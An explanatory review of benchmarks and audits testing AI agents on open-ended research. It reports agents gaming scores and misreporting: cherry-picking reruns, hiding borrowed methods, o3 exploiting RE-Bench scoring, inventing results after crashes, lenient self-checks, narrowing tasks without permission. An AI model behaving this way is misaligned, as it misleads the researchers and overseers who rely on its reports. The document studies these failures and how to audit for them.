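Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and keep going until it succeeded or gave up. Epoch AI then measured each method's improvement over a strong existing baseline as a share of SDPO's improvement over the same baseline.

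On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human gain, apparently by copying earlier methods available to it. But its method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar running times and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task, Sol's share was 15%. According to the full report of the same title (Owen, 2026), Fable 5's share was 2%, which is practically no improvement.

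The agents' own write-ups made their results look better than they were. After struggling to make progress, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond fabrication* that the agents submitted the best result for each dataset, and that little of the claimed improvement remained once Epoch AI removed this selection. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol did not mention them at all.

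The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of the model during training). Owen and Bye are still unsure how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The reported gain is equally misleading to readers of the write-up in each case.

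The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They described at length mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work that the models, according to their own reasoning, had drawn on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. Checking each sentence for false statements would therefore have missed the problem, and Epoch AI's researchers had to check every result themselves.

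A scorer can make this kind of selection much less rewarding by basing each score on many runs. The forum post *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (2026) describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Each solution's score comes from 200 runs, so a single lucky run has almost no effect.

InnovationEval's percentages come from one target paper, so they are a rough guide to what agents can invent. Epoch AI also chose SDPO because it had worked, which makes the comparison harder for the agents. Many human teams presumably spent similar effort on training methods that did not work, and a typical human project might achieve much less than SDPO did. This does not excuse the agents' write-ups, since an agent can still report that it found nothing.

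### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found much stronger performance on a different kind of task. It measures how well a model chooses experiments and learns from them. Its eight tasks come from AI development, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model, and each has a numerical score. The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes experiments and interprets their results but never writes code. A second agent, the Coder, runs the experiments and reports back. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a model can't score higher just by being a better programmer. An attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 or 120 hours overall, whichever comes first.

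Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, to work under the same limits and with the same Coder. They compared the average of each model's runs with the best expert attempt, which somewhat favours the experts. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model has a "compute multiplier" of 2. Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

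This result is compatible with InnovationEval because a model can do well on TasteVal without a new idea. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. Every component in those submissions already existed in the literature, as did every component in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts did not invent anything either. Most of their submissions (72%) combined existing components, 20% followed a standard recipe and 8% changed the structure of a component. TasteVal therefore measures how quickly a researcher finds a good combination of known methods, which is useful but is not what InnovationEval required.

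TasteVal also gives its Researchers unusually clear feedback, a fast and reliable score for each submission from data much like the final test's. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that withheld this score and how it was calculated. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Claude Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. The experts had the score when they worked, so these figures probably understate how the models would compare with people who also lacked it. InnovationEval's agents had numerical measures, but chance variation between runs was large enough to make a useless method look good.

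In TasteVal, too, the models handled chance variation worse than the experts did. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best experts began by measuring how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed (the number that sets the random choices in training). This weakness does less harm in TasteVal because the final score comes from held-out data.

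The two evaluations also tested different models. InnovationEval's main results are for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in June and July 2026, while TasteVal's best result is for Opus 5.5, which came out in September. Newer models may well do better at invention too, but TasteVal's results give some reason to expect slower progress there. Since December 2025, the leading models' compute multiplier, which reflects how fast they reach the experts' scores, has doubled about every three months, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled about every 15 months.

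The use of a separate Coder probably doesn't explain the difference between the evaluations. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.84 as a Researcher and 0.80 when it did both jobs itself, which isn't a meaningful difference. But TasteVal tests a model's conclusions only through the experiments they lead to, so a Researcher with the wrong explanation for an improvement isn't penalized if its next experiment still works.

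### Leaked answers and exploited scores

When a benchmark uses problems with known answers, those answers may end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination. This happened to InnovationEval before Epoch AI published the results. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out in the meantime, and both showed signs of having memorised details of the SDPO paper.

Astra got the highest score of any model in the evaluation with a method derived from a partial version of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its write-up, though it had searched the starting code for that name. Someone who saw only the score and the write-up could easily have thought Astra invented the method. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments.

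Neither of these models matched the original result, even though both knew the answer. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that agents have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

Developers can keep their tasks secret to prevent contamination, as Jaffe and Sherburn did, but outsiders then can't check whether the tasks and scoring are sound. Benchmarks often need such checks. Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, judged three to be flawed and did not have enough information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

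Agents can also get a high score without doing the task. METR reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had exploited the scoring in about 30% of its RE-Bench runs. In one run, o3 was supposed to write a faster program, but instead it found and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed. TasteVal's developers had an auditing agent examine every run for this behaviour, and people confirmed each case it flagged. The audit found no violations in the final submissions of the newest models. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute this partly to instructions and tasks they designed to prevent violations.

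Cheating by an agent can make a measurement almost meaningless, even when the evaluator detects it. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The result depended heavily on how METR treated the attempts in which Sol had cheated. Counting them as failures gave about 11.3 hours, according to R&D World. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, partly because this removed the data for several of the longest tasks. R&D World reported that METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

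MLE-bench scores only a file of predictions and RE-Bench only a working solution, so even a fairly earned score is little evidence that the agent's report is honest. *SciWorkBench* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for mainly measuring whether the agent completes the task. This newer benchmark also covers whether evidence supports the agent's conclusions. Researchers found the inflated claims in InnovationEval by comparing the write-ups with the transcripts and the runs.

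These benchmarks provide good evidence that agents are competent at problems with a known answer or a reliable score. But much of AI research does not take that form, as AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) points out. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists for unanswered questions, and so had to grade the agents' papers without a reference result.

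## Benchmarks on research questions with no known answer

When nobody has answered a research question, there is no score to beat and no published result to compare with, so someone has to judge the agent's paper itself. Peer review, the obvious method, is unreliable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also generate many papers with little effort, submit them, and announce only the acceptances.

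A language model can do the judging instead. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) took 201 topics from machine-learning workshops and had agents choose an idea, run experiments and write a paper. Two LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored the work. Ten experienced human reviewers graded papers by the same criteria, and their scores differed from the LLM scores about as much as from each other.

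The benchmark's two LLM judges disagreed about which of two systems was better. On a ten-point scale, Gemini gave papers by the AI Scientist-v2 an average of 5.0 and papers by the benchmark's own agent 2.2. Claude gave them 3.5 and 5.7, respectively. The benchmark averages the two judges' scores, which hides this disagreement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also run the experiments for the benchmark's own agent, so it was partly grading its own work.

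Chen and colleagues also found that in eight of ten tasks, the coding agent based its reported results on synthetic or placeholder data. The run records showed that when an experiment crashed, the agent generated plausible numbers and carried on, even when explicitly told not to invent results. The human reviewers, who mostly read the papers, caught some of these cases. One noticed that a paper reported a score of 0.65 for random guessing, which should score about 0.5. The LLM judges caught more, because they could also read the code and logs. The agent used a model from early 2025, so the eight-in-ten rate is now mainly of historical interest.

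### Setting the conditions in advance

Before any agent started work, Lee and colleagues asked scientists which question to pursue and what an acceptable paper would have to contain, which made the papers easier to grade. For example, if nobody knows whether wind or rain keeps a bicycle scheme's customers at home, a transport researcher could still require the study to compare windy days with and without rain, and every number in the paper to match a saved run. A grader can check both requirements without knowing the answer. Failing either one makes a paper unacceptable, but a paper that meets both may still be wrong or uninteresting.

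*Into the Unknown* has 15 research directions from ten scientists, mostly at US national laboratories. Each direction follows up on one of the scientist's own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. About half are exploratory. One is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. The agent has to work out which experiment would answer the question, and there is no single score to improve.

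The scientists first described each direction in two or three sentences. Claude Opus 5 expanded these into a detailed task description and two rubrics, which the scientists corrected with 112 edits. Many of the edits made a vague standard precise. For example, one draft required faster results on the "vast majority" of five test functions. The final version defines the best outcome as matching the existing methods' accuracy with at most half the measurements on at least four of the five.

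A paper has to pass three gates:

- **Integrity:** the paper contains no invented or unverifiable claims, and its numbers match the logs.
- **Completeness:** the paper, code and records include everything the task requires.
- **Sufficiency:** the work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

The agents could read all of these conditions in the task description, so they did not fail because of hidden requirements.

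Nine agents each wrote one paper on every direction, 135 in total. They had the original paper with its code and data, internet access, and computing resources chosen in consultation with the scientists. They had no time limit. When an agent stopped, the harness restarted it to review and improve its work, up to five times or until the agent judged the paper complete. The average paper took about 14 hours.

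GPT-6 Astra graded every paper four times, with access to the code and logs. A condition counted as met only if at least three of the four gradings marked it as met.

### What the agents achieved

None of the 135 papers passed all three gates, and 114 failed the integrity gate. The only complete paper, from GPT-6 Astra, also passed the integrity gate, but no paper met all of the scientist's conditions for success.

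| Agent's model | Papers that passed integrity, of 15 | Integrity conditions met | Completeness and success conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.7% | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 66.8% |
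| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 44.3% |

The table is further evidence that capability and credibility are separate. Fable 5 met nearly as many of the completeness and success conditions as Sol, but far fewer of the integrity conditions. Opus 5 did better research than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but did worse on integrity.

The most common integrity failure was a mismatch between the paper and its code or planned procedure, which the judge found in 90 papers. Reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85 papers, and 68 claimed work the agent had not done. Less often, agents used held-out data during development (23 papers), drew misleading comparisons or conclusions (21) or misreported the results of the older method they were comparing against (15). Only two papers presented numbers typed into the code as if the program had computed them, a kind of invention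 that was common in MLR-Bench. However, most of the failures show up only when someone compares the paper with its files.

All-or-nothing grading is a large part of the reason for the zero in the headline result. If a rubric has 20 conditions and an agent meets each one independently 84% of the time, roughly Astra's rate for completeness and success, it would meet all 20 in about 3% of its papers. At Astra's integrity rate of 97.8%, it would meet all 20 in 64% of its papers.

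Lee and colleagues also graded the papers more leniently, passing a paper at a gate if it met at least 90% of that gate's conditions. Under this rule, Astra passed integrity on 13 papers, and Sol and Opus 5.5 on nine each. Four of Astra's papers passed sufficiency, as did three each from Sol and Opus 5.5 and two from Fable 5. The other six agents still passed integrity on none of their 90 papers, so their failures were not due to a single missed condition.

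Strict grading makes the most sense for integrity, since a single false claim about what the agent did is a good reason to distrust the rest of the paper. It is harsher on completeness, where the judge faulted 128 papers for missing or inadequate files and records, such as a dated plan written before the experiments. These records matter to anyone checking the work, but a paper without them could still be correct. The judge faulted fewer papers, 83, for failing to meet the scientist's scientific targets.

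### What the run records show

To find out why the papers fell short, Lee and colleagues examined the records of 64 runs by the seven agents other than Astra and Opus 5.5. An AI agent first searched each record for three kinds of behaviour that the researchers had chosen in advance. Three of the researchers then checked every label and settled their disagreements by discussion.

The most common problem was lenient self-checking, which occurred in 58 of the 64 runs. The agent did a limited check and took it as proof that the whole task was finished. For example, Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but its launch program included them at only one setting. Fable 5 then wrote another program to check that every experiment had finished, but this program took its list of experiments from the launch program, not from the original plan. It reported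 that 41 of 41 experiments were complete, although four planned experiments had never started. In later reviews, Fable 5 relied on this report and did not notice that the four were missing.

The checker was an ordinary program that counted correctly, and it could have caught a crashed run. But it checked against the schedule, so it couldn't catch experiments that the schedule omitted. A checker that read the original plan would have found the four missing experiments, even if Fable 5 had written that checker.

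Opus 4.8 made a similar mistake in another run. The task required results for all eight combinations of two hardware layouts and four test problems. The model checked only the four combinations with the second layout, then recorded all eight as passed. In a chemistry run, it searched its paper for placeholders, broken references and formatting errors, and found none. It later read the whole text and discovered that a table listed only 17 of the 27 features its method used.

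In 34 runs the agent backtracked too little. It recognised that it had missed a requirement, but reported the shortfall or accepted a weaker solution instead of trying another approach. In one run, Sol was developing a new way to model the forces between atoms. Its method beat the older one in one test but did worse when fitted to the full dataset and on all three of the other materials it tried. After many attempts to improve the method, Sol acknowledged these failures and made them the focus of its paper. A reader would learn that the method had failed, so this counts against Sol's research ability but not its credibility.

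The remaining category covers 21 runs in which agents narrowed the task without permission, by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison. In one chemistry study, Opus 5 found that 51 of its 60 training runs lacked a required step-by-step record. It repeated ten runs to produce the records, then declared the gap closed.

These records can't establish that the behaviours caused the failures, because none of the 64 runs produced a paper that passed all three gates. Lenient self-checking may have contributed, since it appeared in every inspected run by six of the agents but in only six of Sol's twelve, and Sol was the only one of these seven agents to pass the integrity gate on any paper. The search covered only three behaviours chosen in advance, so it could also have missed other causes.

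Running longer did not seem to improve the agents' results. When Lee and colleagues compared different agents on the same direction, the ones that ran longer tended to meet fewer conditions, probably because the slowest agents were also among the weakest. Across runs by the same agent on different directions, they found no clear relationship between running time and quality.

### How reliable the grades are

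Astra graded all the papers, including its own, and may have missed some of its own errors, so its count of 11 passes on integrity could be too high. This bias would not explain why so many of the other agents' papers failed.

Chance also has some effect on the grades. Astra graded each paper in a sample of 52 four times, and all four gradings agreed on whether the paper passed the integrity gate for 86.5% of the papers. For a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, the figure was 69.2%.

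To test the judge against people, Lee and colleagues gave the scientists anonymous papers by Opus 5, Fable 5 and Sol on the scientists' own research directions. They split the scientists' comments into separate criticisms and looked for each one in the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with all 41 criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal. The scientists made 133 criticisms when asked for a paper's major weaknesses. The rubrics covered 94% of these, and the judge agreed with 83% of the ones they covered. On scientific quality and impact, the rubrics covered 75% of the criticisms, and the judge agreed with 64% of those.

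In one disagreement, the judge praised a materials-science paper for comparing its method with many earlier ones. The scientist thought these passages only summarised the earlier work and did not explain why the new method was designed that way.

This comparison is good evidence that the judge detects the faults scientists notice. It is weaker evidence that the judge is right to fail a paper, because it started from the scientists' criticisms and so could not reveal faults that only the judge found. The scientists were also not asked whether a paper matched its code and logs, so their answers do not confirm the 114 integrity failures. The scientists saw no papers by Astra or Opus 5.5, where the verdicts were closest.

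The benchmark also has no human comparison, so it measures only how far agents fall short of a stated standard. Scientists' own papers might fail many of the same conditions, especially the ones about keeping complete records.

With only 15 directions, each agent's pass rate is also uncertain. Astra passed integrity on 11, which is compatible with a long-run pass rate anywhere from about 48% to 89%. An agent that could pass all three gates 18% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of not passing all three on any of the 15 directions. Lee and colleagues chose only problems that an agent could pursue entirely in code, so the results may not carry over to laboratory work, which has its own sources of error.

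### Authors grading agents on their own questions

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, then had one author from each paper review the result as a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewer has spent months on the same question.

One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for analysing tables receives data unlike the data it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from several developers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and more for graphics processors.

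The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering. They debugged their rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and needed people to fix only one problem in their environment, a bug in the harness. Their early ideas resembled the human authors' ideas, but they tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before its original deadline, and then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of this kind could work.

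The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The failed experiments did not support a claim about all possible signals. Checking each number against its log would not have caught this error, because the experiments were real.

The agents sent their drafts to a separate AI reviewer and to outside AI reviewing tools, which raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The separate reviewer never recommended acceptance. But the serious objections were mixed with minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside tools. Because both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether an AI reviewer recognises bad papers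 or rejects everything.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the study of unfamiliar data with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex harness. Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. It used a real dataset that had changed, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. Sol made no new contribution and plainly reported a negative result.

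Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which they disclose as a possible bias. The agents had to produce a paper and could not just report failure, which may have encouraged the overreaching negative conclusion. Newer models have come out since, but the results for Astra and Opus 5.5 in *Into the Unknown* suggest that they still have trouble with open questions.

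The two studies seem to disagree about how honest the agents are. Opus 4.8 failed the integrity gate on all 15 of its papers in *Into the Unknown*, but Kirgis and colleagues read the code and logs from their own runs and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. Their agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them.

This is partly because the studies looked for different things. Kirgis and colleagues looked for misrepresentation that made a conclusion more compelling, whereas even a careless mismatch between paper and code fails the integrity gate. The agents also had different instructions. In the shadow evaluations, a lead agent was told to double-check its subordinate agents' work. The subordinates invented or misrepresented results five times, and the lead agent caught all five before the final draft.

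## Audits that compare agents' papers with their files

In one paper from *Into the Unknown*, an agent wrote that it had trained a model for 400 epochs (passes through the training data), but its logs show 320. Both numbers are plausible, so nobody could find this error without looking beyond the paper. An auditor does so by tracing each claim to the code, logs and data behind it.

AI reviewers seem to miss most unsupported claims. *VeriLoop* (2026) cites an audit called FabScore, which classed 21.2% of the claims in a set of AI-written papers as fabricated. AI reviewers had overlooked 86.2% of those claims. In *Into the Unknown*, agents usually did not make results up, although the word "fabricated" suggests that they do.

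### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Alfaqeeh and colleagues revisited all 540 gradings of the benchmark's 135 papers, then checked and labelled 256 individual numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of these numbers, 45 were settings or extraction errors, leaving 211 reported results. The annotators could trace 158 of these results to a matching result in the agent's files.

Of the other 53 numbers, 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and six were not in the files at all. The sample included extra numbers that an automated checker had approved. After a correction for this, misattributed numbers made up 81% of the unsupported ones.

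One paper reported that a method increased the number of operations in a quantum circuit by a factor of 1.57. In the files, 1.57 was the running time of one step, in seconds. Other papers reported the older method's result as the new method's, or a single run's result as the average of three runs.

Even the six missing numbers may not have been invented, since an agent could have computed a value without saving it or copied it from an earlier publication. The 47 misattributed numbers could be careless mistakes or deliberate choices, because an agent that picks a better-looking number from another run leaves the same files as one that copies the wrong line by accident.

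### Why searching for the number fails

Suppose the bicycle agent writes, "Adding wind speed cut the average error on the test month to 380.4 hires," when the wind program's error on that month was 396.1. The figure 380.4 is in the files, but it is the error of a program that used rain, measured on that program's training data. A check that only searched the files for 380.4 would find it and miss the mistake.

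Agents' files contain so many numbers that a simple search can find a match for almost any value. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' samples, such a search found matches for between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. The researchers also changed the last digits of reported numbers to create values that were certainly wrong, and 88% of these still matched a number in the files.

Their own checker looks at the words around a number as well as its value. It is an ordinary program with no language model in it, and it works in five steps:

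1. It extracts each number in the paper that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It also keeps the surrounding text or, for a table, the row label, column header and caption.
2. It collects the numbers in the agent's result files with their labels, such as file names and column headers. It skips the agent's code, notes and drafts, because a number typed there is no evidence that an experiment produced it.
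3. It finds every entry that rounds to the reported number, and sets aside bulk data such as long lists of raw values.
4. It scores how well each entry's label fits the claim.
5. It repeats the search with ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers in the same sentence.

Let C be the set of meaningful words around the claim and E the set of words in the entry's label. The score is the number of words C and E share, divided by √(|C ∪ E| × |C|), where |C| is the number of words in C and |C ∪ E| is the number of distinct words in the two sets combined. The checker requires a score of at least 0.12.

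The bicycle sentence has nine meaningful words: adding, wind, speed, cut, average, error, test, month and hires. A result labelled "wind, test, error" shares three of them and scores 3/√(9 × 9) = 0.33. The rain program's result, labelled "rain, train, error", shares one and scores 1/√(11 × 9) = 0.10, so the checker doesn't certify the claim. But if 380.4 had been the wind program's error on its training data, the label "wind, train, error" would have scored 0.21 and passed this step. The method is better at catching numbers from unrelated experiments than from closely related ones.

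The decoys for 380.4 run from 379.4 to 381.4 in steps of 0.2. If one of them, say 380.8, matches an entry whose label fits just as well, the match for 380.4 could be a coincidence, so the checker does not certify it. With the word score alone, the checker would have certified 18.9% of the deliberately wrong values. The decoys reduced this to 1.3%, but they also made the checker miss more of the traceable numbers.

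### What the checker's verdicts mean

The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and the annotators had judged 78 of these traceable (92%). Of the 85, 29 came from papers that the researchers had set aside for a final test, and 27 of those were traceable. After correcting for how the researchers chose the sample, about 69% of all the reported results in the set-aside papers were traceable, compared with 95% of the certified ones. Certification is therefore useful evidence that a result is traceable, but it would be weaker evidence for an agent that gets most of its numbers wrong.

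The checker certified 23% of the results. Among those it did not certify, 57% were traceable in the final test and 72% in the earlier sample, so treating "not verified" as "false" would reject more good numbers than bad ones. The checker often failed on sentences that reported several numbers, because the extra words lowered the score.

An auditor can also mistake a gap in the records for misconduct. If an agent logs 30 successes in 40 trials and reports a 75% success rate, the 75% figure may not appear in any file. *VeriLoop* classes such a calculation as a gap in provenance rather than a defect, provided it is disclosed and correct.

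Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the evidence that the annotators had seen. It accepted about 95% of the traceable results, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The checker accepted seven of the 53 unsupported results. Among results not used to tune either method, 51 of the 52 that both methods accepted were traceable. An auditor could reasonably let the checker approve what it can and use a language model to decide which of the remaining numbers a person should look at first.

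These figures come from one benchmark, and the two annotators were on the research team. They did agree on 45 of the 48 numbers that both labelled.

When the researchers ran the checker on 99 of the benchmark's papers, it certified on average 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers, 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and between 8% and 17% of each other agent's. Opus 5.5 scored 14%, although the benchmark's judge had rated its integrity about as highly as Sol's. The judge tested only two or three conditions about numbers per paper, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest it may have checked the headline results and missed problems elsewhere. They have not labelled enough of Opus 5.5's numbers to confirm this.

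### A different judge passed twice as many papers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers for integrity, using the same instructions and rubrics as the official judge, Astra. Astra had passed six of the 30. Opus passed five of those six and seven that Astra had failed, for a total of 12.

Each judge was consistent when it graded a paper again, so the gap between them is mostly a real difference in judgment, though part of it may come from their different harnesses. Both judges ranked agents built on OpenAI's models first, then those built on Anthropic's, then those built on open-weight models. Relative to Astra, Opus was most lenient towards agents built on models from Anthropic, its own developer, but with only 30 papers this could be chance.

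Nobody has checked which judge was right when they disagreed, so the order of the three groups is more reliable than the pass and fail counts, including the 114 integrity failures in *Into the Unknown*.

### ScientistOne's rule and its four audits

A developer can also build the audit trail while the agent works. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues at Google (2026) propose the rule that every claim must trace through a recorded chain to a source. A citation must lead to a real publication that matches what the paper says about it, a number must lead to a recorded output, and a description of a method must lead to the code that implements it. A conclusion must follow from other claims that meet the rule.

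Their research agent, also called ScientistOne, tries to follow this rule from the start. It takes its references from a scholarly database, never from the model's memory. Before writing a paper, it drafts a list of claims, each tagged with a source such as a line in a log. A program checks that the sources exist and that the main scores match, and a language model looks for exaggeration and contradictions. After the agent writes the paper, another check compares the claims with their sources.

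The team then audited 75 finished papers, 15 from each of five AI research systems, on five problems in computer systems, such as moving data cheaply between cloud regions. They reran the code to check whether it reproduced the reported score, and looked up every reference. A panel of LLM judges assessed whether the code broke the rules of the task and whether the paper described the algorithm in the code.

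| System | Papers whose score came back | Papers whose code broke the rules | References with no matching publication | Papers whose method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
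| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

All five systems used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the differences between them come mostly from their harnesses. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher let the model write references from memory, and about 21% of DeepScientist's references and about 9% of AI-Researcher's matched no publication.

Misattribution appeared here as well. In four of the seven AI Scientist-v2 papers that failed the score check, the system had reported a score from a different experiment. In one, the submitted program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, the score from an ablation.

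AutoResearchClaw writes its papers without access to the logic of its code, and the papers often described an algorithm that the code did not contain. One of these papers reported a score within 3% of the true one, so rerunning the code would have raised little suspicion. Another reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1 because it used its own measure instead of the benchmark's, though its argument was consistent throughout.

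Some of the comparisons are unfair to the other systems. Meng and colleagues had to adapt all four to tasks they were not designed for, and for this reason advise readers to disregard AI Scientist-v2's figures for broken rules and mismatched methods.

### ScientistTwo

The same Google group's successor, *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), gave an agent system 107 problems from papers at leading machine-learning conferences. The system improved on the published results in 86 of them. The median improvement was 7.7%, but a few very large gains raised the average to 25.2%. Each problem took about two and a half days and $3,765.

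ScientistTwo looks for weaknesses in the published method and generates ideas for fixing them. It tests the ideas on part of the benchmark, then on all of it. It runs ablations on the best idea and writes a paper. An AI reviewer criticises the draft, and the system runs more experiments in response.

Nam and colleagues ran the four audits on 49 of the 86 papers, and all 49 passed every audit. Rerunning the code reproduced all the reported scores, and all 1,814 references were real. Most of the papers would have passed without the system's three extra checking agents, but these agents prevented the remaining failures. One discards solutions that break the rules, another finds false references, and the third compares the paper with the code so that a writing agent can correct the paper. Without these agents, the method described in the paper matched the code in 39 of 50 papers, and 19 of 1,840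 references were false.

Correcting the text to match the code helps readers learn what the system actually did, but it doesn't make the experiment better.

### What an audit by a system's own makers can show

The failures that Google's researchers found in other systems are believable, because people confirmed every problem flagged by the first three checks (scores, rules and references) in the *ScientistOne* audit. The clean results for Google's own systems are weaker evidence, because the audit may miss failures, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how many.

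They also report one such miss in a footnote. In one run of a task to rearrange a table so that a language model could process it more efficiently, ScientistOne's code scrambled the columns in a way the scoring program did not check for. Only one of five LLM judges flagged this, so it was not counted as a violation. The judges flagged the same trick when AI-Researcher used it, and it is the only violation in AI-Researcher's row of the table. Judged by the same standard, ScientistOne would also have had one violation.

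ScientistOne's other recorded failure was a paper that described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" when the code was a simple fixed procedure. In Google's announcement, *Science One Framework*, Meng and Pfister (2026) give the same phrase as an example of what the competing systems wrote, but the research paper reports it only for ScientistOne.

The samples are also small. A system that fails the score check 22% of the time would pass 12 out of 12 about one time in 20. A system that fails it 6% of the time would match ScientistTwo's 49 out of 49 about as often.

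A more basic difficulty is that both systems work towards the properties that the audit measures. Nam and colleagues provide some evidence of the effect, from the AI reviewers that scored the same 49 papers. ScientistTwo revised its drafts to satisfy a reviewer called ScholarPeer, which would have accepted 23 of the first drafts, 39 after one round and 46 after two. A second reviewer, which played no part in the revisions, would have accepted 24, 36 and 34. The first round improved the papers by both reviewers' standards, but the second improved them only by ScholarPeer's. No comparable outside audit exists for the integrity checks.

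A paper can also pass the audits and still contain important errors. ScientistTwo chooses its best idea by comparing scores on the full benchmark, and the paper then reports those same scores. Some of the gain may therefore be luck, as in the bicycle study where the agent reported the best of twenty variants. Rerunning the winning code won't reveal this, because it reproduces the same score.

ScientistOne also checks whether each number is within 5% of a number in the log line that the agent cited, and 627 of 639 passed. With that tolerance, 380 and 396 hires would count as the same result. The agent could also cite a line from the wrong experiment and still pass, the error that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found most often.

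Outsiders can partly test these claims, because Meng and colleagues have released 21 of ScientistOne's papers with the code for their solutions.

### What developers disclose

Most developers release less than an auditor needs. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems and found that developers had released code for 20 (83%) of them, but had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to repeat a run for only nine (38%). For 16 systems, the developers explained how they selected the results they reported, and for only nine did they describe a method of checking whether an idea was new.

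The figures for code and traces are more reliable, because a second coder agreed with the first on 90% of the judgments about released material but on only 60% of those about selection and novelty. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code runs, so the share of systems whose results an outsider could reproduce may be lower than 38%.

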